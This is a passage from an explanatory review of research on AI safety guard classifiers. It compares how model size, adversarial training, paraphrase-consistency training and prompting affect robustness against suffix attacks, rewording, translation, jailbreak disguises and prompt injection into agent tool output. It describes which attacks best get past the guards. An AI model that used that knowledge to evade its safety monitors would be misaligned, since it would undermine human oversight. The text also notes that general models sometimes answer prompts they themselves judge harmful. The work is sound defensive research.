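| GCG | BEAST | Carried over at every size, with no advantage for larger classifiers |
| Random strings | GCG | Small classifiers gained more than large ones |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG 90% of the way through the text | Large classifiers kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
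| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start of the text | No size was reliably robust |

The result for moved strings is the study's best evidence that larger classifiers handle unfamiliar attacks better. A small classifier may learn to discount the last few words of a text, which fails when the string appears earlier. A larger one seems to learn a defense that depends less on position. The advantage also depends on the task, since the 0.5B Qwen2.5 classifier handled the moved string on Spam but not on Harmless.

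This kind of learning failed against strings at the start of the text at every model size. The researchers used only one random seed for that test because it was expensive, so the result supports a general conclusion better than a ranking of sizes.

According to the 2024 post, training on random strings protected only the larger classifiers against GCG. The final version reversed this finding, with the training reducing GCG's success rate against small classifiers from above 95% to below 75% but doing little for large ones. The earlier test ran GCG for ten steps and the later one for up to 128, which may explain the change. Howe and colleagues suggest that small classifiers benefited from learning something simple, such as ignoring odd endings, that no longer helps larger ones.

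The results for the moved strings match those for Anthropic's input classifiers, where larger classifiers handled unfamiliar transformations better. The other rows of the table show that larger classifiers can also perform the same as smaller ones, or worse, against unfamiliar attacks.

### The offense-defense curve

Both sides can spend more, so Howe and colleagues also asked how much extra effort adversarial training forces on an attacker. For each Pythia classifier, they plotted the compute spent on adversarial training against the compute an attacker needs per text to reach a success rate of 2%. Both axes are logarithmic and show shares of pretraining compute. A straight line on such a plot corresponds to

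attack compute = c × (training compute)ˢ

where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. With a slope of 1, an attacker would have to double their compute each time the defender doubled theirs. All the slopes were below 1.

The study plots the curves but doesn't give fitted values, so the example below assumes a slope of 0.5. Its first row is a plausible starting point within the plot's range.

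| Adversarial training, share of pretraining compute | Attack compute per text for 2% success, share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.4% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.6% | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

When the defender doubles the training from 0.1% to 0.2%, the attacker needs only 41% more compute to keep the same success rate. The defender has to quadruple the training to double the compute the attacker needs. If both sides double their compute, the success rate therefore rises. With a equal to 1 in the earlier formula, it would go from 2% to about 2.8%.

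Which side uses more compute in total depends on the number of texts attacked as well as the slope, because the defender trains the classifier once but the attacker needs compute for every text. For a Pythia classifier with 909 million parameters, pretraining took about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. Raising adversarial training from 0.1% to 0.4% of that amount would take the defender an extra 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations and add 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per text for the attacker. The two totals are equal after 30,000 texts, of which about 600 would get past the classifier. That could be a good tradeoff for a spam filter that faces millions of messages, but it is a poor one if a single success is enough to do serious harm.

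Howe and colleagues nevertheless think that defenders could eventually gain the advantage, because the curves for larger classifiers are higher. When classifiers are adversarially trained with the same share of their pretraining compute, attacking a larger one takes a larger share of its pretraining compute. If the curves keep rising as models grow, an attack on one text will at some size take more compute than the defender's training, even though every slope is still below 1.

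That point is far away. Across the plotted range, attacking a single text takes very roughly one ten-thousandth as much compute as the adversarial training, and the researchers do not estimate how large a classifier would have to be to close the gap. The trend may also partly reflect the lead that some larger classifiers had before adversarial training, since the training did not widen it. On tasks where size gives no such lead, the curves might not rise in the same way. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attacker used a method not included in the training.

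### StrongREJECT and safety-trained models

In the study's one test of models that write answers, Howe and colleagues ran GCG against the chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful questions from StrongREJECT, and GPT-4o judged whether each response answered the question. They counted only questions that the model had refused before the attack. The attack succeeded less often with each increase in size, from 0.5B to 14B.

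The researchers attribute this steady trend to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. The chat models' curve resembles those of classifiers after several rounds of adversarial training. On this reading, size helps a model make use of safety training but helps much less without it. The test cannot separate the effects of size and safety training because it includes no chat models without safety training.

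Counting only the questions a model refused before the attack also affects the comparison. The 0.5B model initially refused about 56% of the questions, and the 14B model about 98%. The small model's success rate therefore excludes the roughly 44% of questions for which an attacker needed no special string, and the questions it does cover were probably the more obviously harmful ones. The difference between the two models in practice is larger than the curve suggests. However, StrongREJECT measures refusals, so it is more relevant to the guarded model than to the guard.

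### How far the results apply to guards

A guard with a classification head, such as Anthropic's output classifier, has the same basic design as the classifiers in this study. Howe and colleagues also mention moderation filters as a reason to study classifiers. But a guard's task is much harder than recognizing spam, and the Harmless task is an imperfect substitute for it. Classifiers trained on Harmless are right only 59% to 71% of the time, so many of their correct verdicts are probably close enough for a weak attack to reverse.

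The attacker in this study also has unusual access to the classifier. GCG needs the classifier's weights, which an attacker can get for open guards but not for Anthropic's classifiers. BEAST needs the classifier's scores, and a chatbot normally shows its users only whether it answered. An attacker with neither would have to learn from blocked messages, and the operator could notice thousands of failed attempts from one account.

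An altered prompt that gets past the guard must also get a useful answer from the guarded model. A string that makes the guard misclassify a prompt might also prevent the model from answering it usefully. The experiments attacked only the guards, so their success rates are probably higher than the same searches would achieve against a complete system.

Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, would not reliably catch BEAST's strings. In a sample of 21 attacked texts, the strings raised the maximum perplexity in only two and the average in nine. Perplexity also varied so much between ordinary texts that any cutoff would have produced many errors.

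The classifiers in this study also choose the more likely label, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, while a guard can use a lower one. If a guard blocks every prompt that scores above 0.2, an attack has to push a harmful prompt's score below 0.2, which takes more effort than pushing it below 0.5. A repeat of the experiment on guards would need to attack only the harmful prompts and report the attack compute needed at each model size, again at equal false-positive rates.

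Adversarial training made classifiers of every size much more robust, which is probably the most useful result for guard developers. It is another reason to improve a guard's training before enlarging it. A larger guard would then be worth testing if attacked examples are scarce, or if attackers are likely to vary the attacks it was trained on.

These results cover only attacks that add strings to a text without changing its original wording. Howe and colleagues left for future work attacks that rephrase the text or replace words with synonyms. A person trying to get past a guard is more likely to start by rewording the request, since that requires no access to the guard and no automated search.

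## Whether larger guards hold their verdict when a text is reworded

A guard is consistent if it gives the same verdict to texts that mean the same thing. Consistency matters even without an attacker, because ordinary users phrase the same request in many ways. In the experiments that test rewording, larger guards often flip their verdicts less often, especially on unfamiliar styles, but extra training can change flip rates more than size does.

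Consistency alone is not enough. A guard that allows everything never changes its verdict.

### Paraphrases of the same answer

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, compared a smaller and a larger guard from each of three families: Llama Guard 3 (1B and 8B), Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B and 8B) and ShieldGemma (2B and 9B). They had a small language model answer prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, then paraphrase each answer and discard any paraphrases it classified as different in meaning. Each guard scored each answer and its remaining paraphrases from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

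A label flip occurs when a guard scores an answer and its paraphrase on opposite sides of 0.5. The flip rate is the share of answers with at least one such paraphrase. In one example, a guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, although both are refusals.

Some flips may be justified, because the model that filtered the paraphrases made mistakes. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Keeping only its most confident verdicts raised that share above 90%. In one pair from the study, Llama Guard 3 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. The second sentence allows authorized people in, so a different score isn't necessarily an error.

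### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all versions of an answer similar scores. The training needs no human labels, because its target comes from the guard's own scores:

1. The guard scores the n paraphrases of an answer, giving p₁ to pₙ.
2. The software converts each score to a logit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out the scores near 0 and 1.
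3. It computes the skewness of the logits from their quartiles, as (Q1 + Q3 − 2 × Q2) / (Q3 − Q1). A positive value means that a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, and a negative value that a few score much less safe.
4. It sets a target score p̂ for the whole set. The target is the 25th percentile if the skew is positive, the 75th if it is negative and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric.
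5. Training reduces the average distance from the target, L = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95. The skewness is about 0.74, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.25. The loss is also 0.25, and most of it comes from the last two paraphrases, which the guard had labeled safe. Training pulls their scores down. The mean, 0.48, would have been a much more lenient target.

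When the researchers used the mean as the target, the guards changed their verdicts less often, but their scores shifted toward "safe" and they became less accurate on BeaverTails, a set of answers that people have labeled for safety. With the skew-based target, accuracy rose in five of the six guards, by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points.

Training without labels can also make a guard consistently wrong. If a guard detects the harm in only one of five paraphrases, training moves that correct score toward the four wrong ones. After training, the 2B ShieldGemma had the lowest average flip rate of the six guards, but its accuracy on BeaverTails was only 49%.

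### Flip rates by size, before and after training

The study's main measure is the average of the flip rates for three groups of answers, sorted by original score (up to 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75, and 0.75 or more). The table also gives separate rates for answers the guard originally labeled unsafe and safe. All figures are percentages.

| Guard | Average of bins, before | Average of bins, after | "Unsafe" labels that flip, before | "Unsafe" labels that flip, after | "Safe" labels that flip, before | "Safe" labels that flip, after |
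|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 | 18.2 | 79.5 | 36.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 | 24.7 | 59.1 | 50.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4 | 15.2 | 67.4 | 46.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9 | 9.1 | 79.7 | 65.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 | 6.5 | 63.6 | 33.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 | 15.7 | 59.4 | 35.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

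Training changes the average of bins much more than size does. Before training, the larger guard in each family is less than 7 points better than the smaller one. Training the smaller guard lowers its average by 13 to 33 points.

However, this average can change even when the guard's verdicts don't. Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number. A score above 0.5 stays above 0.5, so every label remained the same, but the average for the 2B ShieldGemma fell from 35.0% to 1.0%. The scaling turned a score of 0.98 into 0.69, which moved many stable "safe" answers into the middle bin and lowered the share of flips there.

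The rates for each label are more informative. For "unsafe" labels, which matter most against an attacker, training again has a larger effect than size. In all three families, the trained small guard flips less often than the large guard, whether or not the large guard is trained. Without training, the large guard flips less often than the small one in two families, but more often in Granite Guardian.

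For "safe" labels, training raised the flip rate in five of the six guards. These small percentages represent many answers. The test set seems to contain about 2,000 answers, because one of the published rates, 0.05%, is impossible with fewer than about 1,800. Llama Guard 3 1B's rates then fit the following counts:

| Llama Guard 3 1B | "Unsafe" labels that flip | "Safe" labels that flip | Total flips |
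|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 39 | About 26 of 2,010 | About 57 |
| After training | 32 of 87 | About 57 of 1,965 | About 89 |

If this reconstruction is right, the flip rate for "unsafe" labels fell because the guard labeled more than twice as many answers unsafe, while the number of flips hardly changed. Training made the guard stricter, which could also explain part of its gain in accuracy. By the same calculation, the untrained 8B guard has about 24 flips in total, fewer than half as many as the untrained 1B, and the trained 8B has at least 31. The larger Llama Guard 3 therefore has an advantage in total flips that the published averages obscure, and training made both sizes less consistent.

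Larger guards have the clearest advantage on styles that the training did not include. Pinneri and Louizos rewrote answers as Shakespearean English, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk. Before training, the larger guard had a lower flip rate in every model family and every score bin. Among answers that the guards confidently scored as safe, the rewrites flipped 49.4% of verdicts for Granite Guardian 2B and 18.9% for the 8B. After training, the larger guard was still steadier in seven of the nine comparisons and tied in one. Anthropic's input classifiers showed a similar result.

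### Rewording and translating a request to an agent

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), of the company Kontext, tested 19 guards that check an AI agent's next action, such as a bank transfer, against the user's request. They reworded or translated only the request and kept the action identical, so the correct verdict stayed the same. They also measured how often verdicts flipped when they changed only spaces, and subtracted that rate from the flip rate for reworded and translated requests.

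Six kinds of English rewording had little effect on the guards' verdicts. General-purpose models prompted to act as guards changed their verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often after rewording than after changes to spacing. The four guards built specifically for agents changed theirs 1.3 to 3.5 points more often on average.

Translation had a larger effect, and that effect depended more on guard size. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters, the average adjusted flip rate was 1.5 points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. Among open guards of 12 to 30 billion parameters, the averages were 0.7 and 2.1, although only two of these guards were tested in Amharic.

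The type of error also tended to change with size. After translation, only guards below 10 billion parameters caught significantly fewer attacks, while several guards of 12 billion or more blocked more harmless actions. With Amharic requests, the 9B Nemotron Nano caught 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks, while the 30B Nemotron 3.5's false-positive rate rose by 5.0 points. The pattern has exceptions, since the 9B Qwen 3.5 changed its verdict more often than both the 4B and a newer 27B Qwen.

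A guard can also pass this test by ignoring the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest guard in the study, gave identical verdicts with and without the request in all 3,660 comparisons. Its stability is therefore weak evidence of how it would judge a harmful text that someone had reworded.

Very small guards can also change their verdict when a text is lengthened. In *Overflip*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that five of nine guards with 22 to 596 million parameters, including the largest, changed labels on lengthened text.

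### Adding robustness to an existing guard

A developer can also add a small component to a guard without changing its original weights. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3. Their analysis suggested that attacks first distort the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network, and that the distortion grows in later layers.

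Gamma-Guard therefore adds a correction to the embedding x:

corrected x = x + γ × Δ(x)

Here Δ is a small network that compresses the 4,096 numbers in each embedding to 512 and expands them again. The factor γ starts at or near zero, so the modified guard initially behaves like the original. Training on 300 ordinary and 300 attacked examples then adjusts γ and Δ. Other added components correct the attention weights, which determine how much each token influences the others, and filter out rapid variation in the first few layers. The researchers report that these changes add less than 0.1% to the parameter count and about 2% to the running time.

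On BeaverTails, correcting only the embeddings left Llama Guard 3 with 58% to 72% accuracy against five attacks. Also correcting the attention in every fifth layer raised accuracy to between 94% and 98%.

The full test used 12 attacks, which add strings, replace words or rewrite whole sentences. The table shows the average accuracy over these attacks. AdvBench is a collection of harmful requests.

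| Test | Llama Guard 2 8B, before | Llama Guard 2 8B, after | Llama Guard 3 8B, before | Llama Guard 3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on BeaverTails | 5% | 95% | 3% | 94% |
| Attacks on XSTest | 15% | 84% | 2% | 92% |
| Attacks on AdvBench | 1% | 78% | 22% | 87% |
| Text without attacks | 100% | 94% | 100% | 92% |

Across the three attack tests, accuracy rises by about 79 points for Llama Guard 2 and 82 for Llama Guard 3. Lv and colleagues call Llama Guard 2 the smaller model and suggest that guards with limited capacity benefit most. The two models have the same nominal size, so the experiment can't support that conclusion.

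These gains probably overstate the protection against new attacks. The 600 training examples came from the same three datasets as the test examples and included the same broad types of attack. The study reports no new search for attacks against the modified guards. Sentence rewriting remained the hardest case, and Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell to 73% and 66% against two such attacks on AdvBench. Accuracy on ordinary text also fell considerably, by 6 to 8 points.

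Even so, such an addition is worth testing first, because it increases running time by 2%, far less than doubling the guard's size would.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Tests can show only that a guard withstood the texts the testers tried. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that the guard flags everything in a defined region. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for such proofs in guards with a classification head. The network turns a text into a vector x, and the head computes

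score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A high score means that the text looks harmful. The researchers drew a box around the vectors of known harmful texts. Because σ always increases, the lowest score in the box is at a corner that is easy to find: take the lower limit of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper limit of each coordinate with a negative one. If the score at that corner is above the threshold, the guard flags every point in the box.

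Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is 0, x₁ lies between 1 and 2, and x₂ lies between 0 and 1. The worst corner is (1, 1), where the sum is 1 and the score is 0.73. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the guarantee holds for the whole box. If x₁ could be as low as 0.2, the sum at the worst corner would be −0.6 and the score would be 0.35, so the proof would fail.

Kezins and colleagues trained guards from BERT and GPT-2, two small older language models, and from Llama 3.1 8B. None of the three received a guarantee, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones, so model size made no difference here. The guards had scored some of the 10,000 known harmful texts below 0.1, and a box that contains even one missed text cannot pass.

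The researchers then replaced the boxes with a probability distribution that models the harmful vectors, and calculated what share of it each guard would flag. The table's last column is calculated from each guard's precision and recall on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts.

| Base model | Threshold | Share of harmful distribution flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 6% |
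| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 80% | 3% |

The results vary with the base model but show no steady trend with size. GPT-2 covers more of the distribution than the much larger Llama, but flags about eight times as many harmless texts. BERT reaches full coverage only at a threshold that flags most harmless texts. The statistical models also differ in form, because the researchers had too little data to use the most detailed kind with Llama's longer vectors.

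Even a successful proof would not guarantee that a guard keeps its verdict when a text is reworded. The proof covers only the head's response to vectors inside the region, and the rest of the network determines each text's vector. A paraphrase of a harmful request could have a vector outside the region, which the proof does not cover.

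## Large general models prompted as guards, compared with smaller trained guards

Most of the guards discussed so far are models trained specifically to classify text. A developer can instead prompt a general language model to judge each message. Prompted guards are usually much larger than trained ones, so comparing the two shows how far general ability can replace specialized training.

Two studies from 2025 had opposite results. In an independent benchmark, general models given a one-sentence instruction scored higher than the guards on the market. At Anthropic, guards trained from a small model did better than a larger model with detailed prompts. Training data probably explains much of the difference, because Anthropic's guards, unlike those on the market, had been trained on the rules they were tested on.

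### The misuse-detection benchmark

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared six general models with five guards on the market. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised prompts. The harmful prompts cover 11 kinds of harm, with about 30 prompts each. The disguises include encodings such as Base64, fictional stories, and rewordings that an attacking language model improved step by step. The guards judged single prompts, not answers.

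The general models, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. Four of the guards are specialized products: Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard. The fifth, NVIDIA's NeMo, sends each message to GPT-3.5 Turbo with a longer prompt, so it is itself a prompted general model. The benchmark's score combines three rates:

score = 0.25 × (plain harmful prompts caught) + 0.25 × (jailbreaks caught) + 0.5 × (plain harmless prompts allowed)

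A guard that blocks everything scores 0.5, and so does one that blocks nothing.

The paper's main table seems to have the labels of its two detection columns swapped. Lakera's rates for the 11 kinds of harm, which cover only plain prompts, average 66.5%, the same figure the table lists for adversarial prompts. The averages for the other four guards also match that column to within a percentage point. The table below therefore switches the two labels.

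| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
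| NeMo (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

All six general models rank above all five guards, though the gap between Mistral Large and NeMo or Lakera is well within the reported uncertainty. Detection rates also vary greatly with the kind of harm. The next table covers plain prompts only and includes Llama Guard 4, which the researchers did not test on jailbreaks.

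| Kind of harm | Six general models | NeMo | Llama Guard 4 12B | Lakera Guard | Other three guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 100% | 100% | 70% | 63% | 0–20% |
| Malware and hacking | 90–100% | 93% | 80% | 90% | 0–53% |
| Harassment and discrimination | 97–100% | 100% | 57% | 50% | 0–7% |
| Disinformation | 70–80% | 87% | 47% | 47% | 0–47% |
| Government decisions | 67–73% | 77% | 57% | 80% | 0–27% |
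| Expert advice | 3–30% | 27% | 47% | 43% | 0% |

Each row has about 30 prompts, so one prompt shifts a rate by about three percentage points. Llama Guard 4 caught an average of about 63% of the plain prompts across all 11 kinds of harm, fewer than any general model.

### General capability as an explanation

Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that how well a system detects misuse depends more on its general capability than on specialized training. They call this a "bitter lesson", after the idea that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialized ones. In their view, the specialized guards respond to the surface patterns of known jailbreaks rather than to the meaning of a prompt. LLM Guard did well on sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none of the prompts encoded in Base64.

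The results support that description of the guards better than they support the general conclusion. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks and injected instructions, so missing a plain request for a bomb recipe is weak evidence of how well they do that. On jailbreaks alone, LLM Guard caught more than DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. However, a blog post about the study, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reports that some guards flag anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The benchmark's score excludes disguised harmless prompts, so it does not penalize these false alarms.

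The expert-advice row also suggests that something besides capability affects the verdicts. GPT-4 can surely recognize a request for professional advice, so it probably missed most of these requests because it did not classify them as harmful. According to the post, the general models' results may reflect their developers' safety policies as well as their ability to detect misuse. The post cites this and the unknown parameter counts of most guards on the market as reasons for not plotting detection against size. The study therefore ranks systems but does not measure an effect of size.

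NeMo, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, can be roughly compared with GPT-4, a stronger general model. NeMo caught about as many plain harmful prompts as GPT-4 but 7 percentage points fewer jailbreaks. The largest difference was in false alarms, which NeMo raised at a rate of 18.9% and GPT-4 at 1.5%. NeMo's rate is uncertain by 14 percentage points either way, and it used a different prompt, but the difference is consistent with the results for trained guards, where larger models also tended to raise fewer false alarms.

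A general model's behavior does not always match its own verdict on a prompt. The two conflicted on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large. Often the model answered a question that it classified as harmful when asked separately. Calling the same model a second time to classify the prompt could therefore stop some harmful answers, but it could take up to twice the computation. In a small trial with 100 prompts, a vote among three general models raised the detection rate to 94%, from 90% for the best single model.

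### A larger comparison in 2026

The specialized guards had improved by the time of the successor benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026). *BELLS-O* covers 33 systems from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All general models received the same prompt, and each trained guard used its own input format. The test of plain requests has 1,400 prompts. The jailbreak test has 6,406, which the researchers made by disguising 720 requests with 13 techniques.

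The best trained guards now matched the best general models on plain harmful content. Both caught 93% to 96% of it, with similarly low false-positive rates. The typical trained guard was about five times as fast. On jailbreaks, the general models had a lower median false-positive rate, and a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets. The closed general models cost 10 to 100 times as much to run. Two specialized detectors performed best on instructions hidden in other text.

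The jailbreak result shows that a buyer who picks a trained guard at random takes a greater risk with disguised prompts than with plain ones. The result is based on medians, so the best trained guard may still match or beat a typical general model.

Waibl and colleagues found that greater capability within a model family did not predict a higher detection rate, though newer or larger models raised fewer false alarms. They write that this is not what the "bitter lesson" would predict. They used static jailbreaks and left out prompts optimized by automated search against a particular model. They could not include Anthropic's classifiers because Anthropic does not offer them to outside developers as a separate product.

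### Anthropic's trained and prompted classifiers

Sharma and colleagues compared their trained guards with prompted ones on held-out jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The trained guards were input and output classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompted guards used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is presumably larger, with instructions alone, with instructions to reason step by step, or with 32 worked examples from the training data.

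The trained pair blocked 95% of the attacks, but raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost by 23.7%. The prompted guards blocked fewer attacks, refused more ordinary messages and cost more.

The paper's averages of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens per exchange allow a rough estimate of the extra cost. The two guards together read all of these tokens. The estimate assumes the list prices after Haiku's price cut, which were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet, and $0.80 per million input tokens for Haiku.

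| System | Cost per million exchanges | Added to the guarded model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model alone | $67,100 | |
| Trained Haiku guards | $15,900 | 24% |
| Prompted Sonnet guards, with or without examples | $59,800 | 89% |
| Prompted Sonnet guards that reason first | $67,000 | 100% |

The estimate for the trained pair agrees with the published 23.7%, so the assumed prices are probably close to those the team used. The 32 examples add nothing in this calculation because Sharma and colleagues assume the operator processes them once and reuses the result.

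More examples would have helped the prompted guards. In a separate experiment, the team gave Sonnet equal numbers of harmful and harmless training examples in its prompt, choosing ones it had misjudged when given no examples. With more examples, Sonnet generally caught more attacks under the same limits on false positives. But each example lengthens the prompt, which limits how many can be added, and Sonnet still did not match the smaller trained classifier. A prompted guard is also harder to use on an answer that is still being written.

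### Narrow rules and matched training data

The trained input classifier and the version of Sonnet without examples received the same prompt template, so the prompt's wording does not explain why the trained input classifier did better. Both were told to flag anything useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons and any attempt to teach the guarded model a code. They were also warned that a request may be hidden in a story or a recipe.

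In the 2025 benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught every undisguised request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so the subject was not too hard for it either. Its difficulty in Anthropic's test must have come from the disguises, the limits on false positives or the exact boundary between allowed and forbidden chemistry.

Training helps with all three. The prompt describes the boundary in general terms, so a prompted guard has to infer finer distinctions from one instruction and at most a few dozen examples. The training data cover specific groups of controlled chemicals and dozens of harmless topics, from fireworks to food preservation. In one test, the team removed the entire harmless half of the constitution. In others, they removed only harmless chemistry, crimes unrelated to chemistry, or harmless topics unrelated to chemistry. Each of these three smaller removals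 made the guards worse, particularly the output classifier.

Earlier training also affects what a general model treats as harmful, which is probably why Anthropic's guards worked better when they started from a base model. Sonnet had gone through refusal training and was not trained further on the new rules, so it had less opportunity to adjust to them.

The narrow domain probably made it easier to cover the boundary with examples, but trained guards can also do well on broad rules. In BELLS-O, the best trained guards did as well as the general models across 11 kinds of harm. How well the training data matches the operator's rules therefore seems to matter more than how narrow those rules are. The guards in the 2025 benchmark lacked that match because outside researchers had chosen the categories and labels.

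Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The guards Anthropic compared differed both in size and in whether they were prompted or trained. A full comparison would test prompted and trained versions of both Haiku and Sonnet on chemical weapons and on a broad set of harms. In Anthropic's experiment with five sizes, larger trained guards caught more attacks, so a trained Sonnet would probably do at least as well as the trained Haiku. If so, the published comparison understates what training adds for a model of a given size.

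### PromptArmor, SpanGuard and narrower questions

Using a smaller model can severely weaken a prompted guard. The clearest evidence comes from prompt injection through an agent's tool output, such as emails and web pages. PromptArmor gives a language model the whole tool output and asks it to find and remove any injected instructions. In *SPANGUARD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran PromptArmor with models of different sizes from three families and found that the attack success rate was markedly higher with smaller models.

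They suspect that the difficulty lies in doing two things at once. The guard has to find a suspicious passage in a long text and also decide whether the user's request authorizes it. Their own defense, SpanGuard, separates the two steps:

1. A language model measures how surprising the start of each new sentence is, given the current block of text. If P is the probability of the first token, the measure is −ln P, which is 1.6 when P is 0.2 and 6.9 when P is 0.001. The software starts a new block when the value reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using harmless tool output.
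2. The model judges each block separately, with the user's request and the block's source for context. It answers two questions: does the block give the assistant a command, and if so, does the user's task authorize it?
3. The software deletes the block unless the model explicitly clears it.

SpanGuard's attack success rate stayed low across the range of sizes. The table shows results on AgentDojo, an agent benchmark, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and guards of about 7 billion parameters.

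| Defense | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 84.0% | 66.3% |
| SpanGuard | 0.3% | 74.6% | 70.5% |

Asking two questions accounts for much of the improvement. When the model had to decide in one step whether a block contained an injected instruction, 18.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.8% for the two questions. The size of the block matters as well. Judging one sentence at a time let 21.6% of attacks through, while judging larger blocks let through 2.1%. (These experiments give different rates for the same SpanGuard design, so only figures from the same experiment are comparable.)

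When the entire tool output was treated as a single block, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 20% of its tasks, presumably because the guard deleted much of the information it needed. The rule that deletes doubtful blocks can thus make an unreliable small model look very secure, so comparisons of guard sizes need to include task completion. Wang and colleagues report that SpanGuard's task completion was broadly comparable to PromptArmor's across sizes.

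SpanGuard also blocked more attacks than PromptArmor when an automated search adapted the hidden instructions to each defense. Under one kind of search, 12.9% of attacks got past SpanGuard and 48.4% got past PromptArmor. Under another, the rates were 0% and 51.6%. All the published rates are multiples of 1/31, which suggests that each search had only 31 targets, but these gaps are too large to be chance alone.

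SpanGuard uses a small model but needs about 37 judgments per task, and it adds 3.9 seconds of delay, compared with 0.9 seconds for PromptArmor. The method also relies on the abrupt break that hidden instructions make in a text, which many jailbreaks lack. For example, a request for a dangerous recipe framed as fiction may contain no such break. Splitting the judgment into simpler questions could help a small guard with jailbreaks, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

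### gpt-oss-safeguard as a classifier and as a chatbot

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models combine the two approaches. OpenAI trained them from its general gpt-oss models to read any policy an operator writes, reason about it and label a text. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with prompted general models and with Safety Reasoner, a similar model that OpenAI uses internally. In the internal test, a verdict counts as correct only if the model applies several policies at once without a mistake.

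| Model | Internal test, accuracy | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking, prompted | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |

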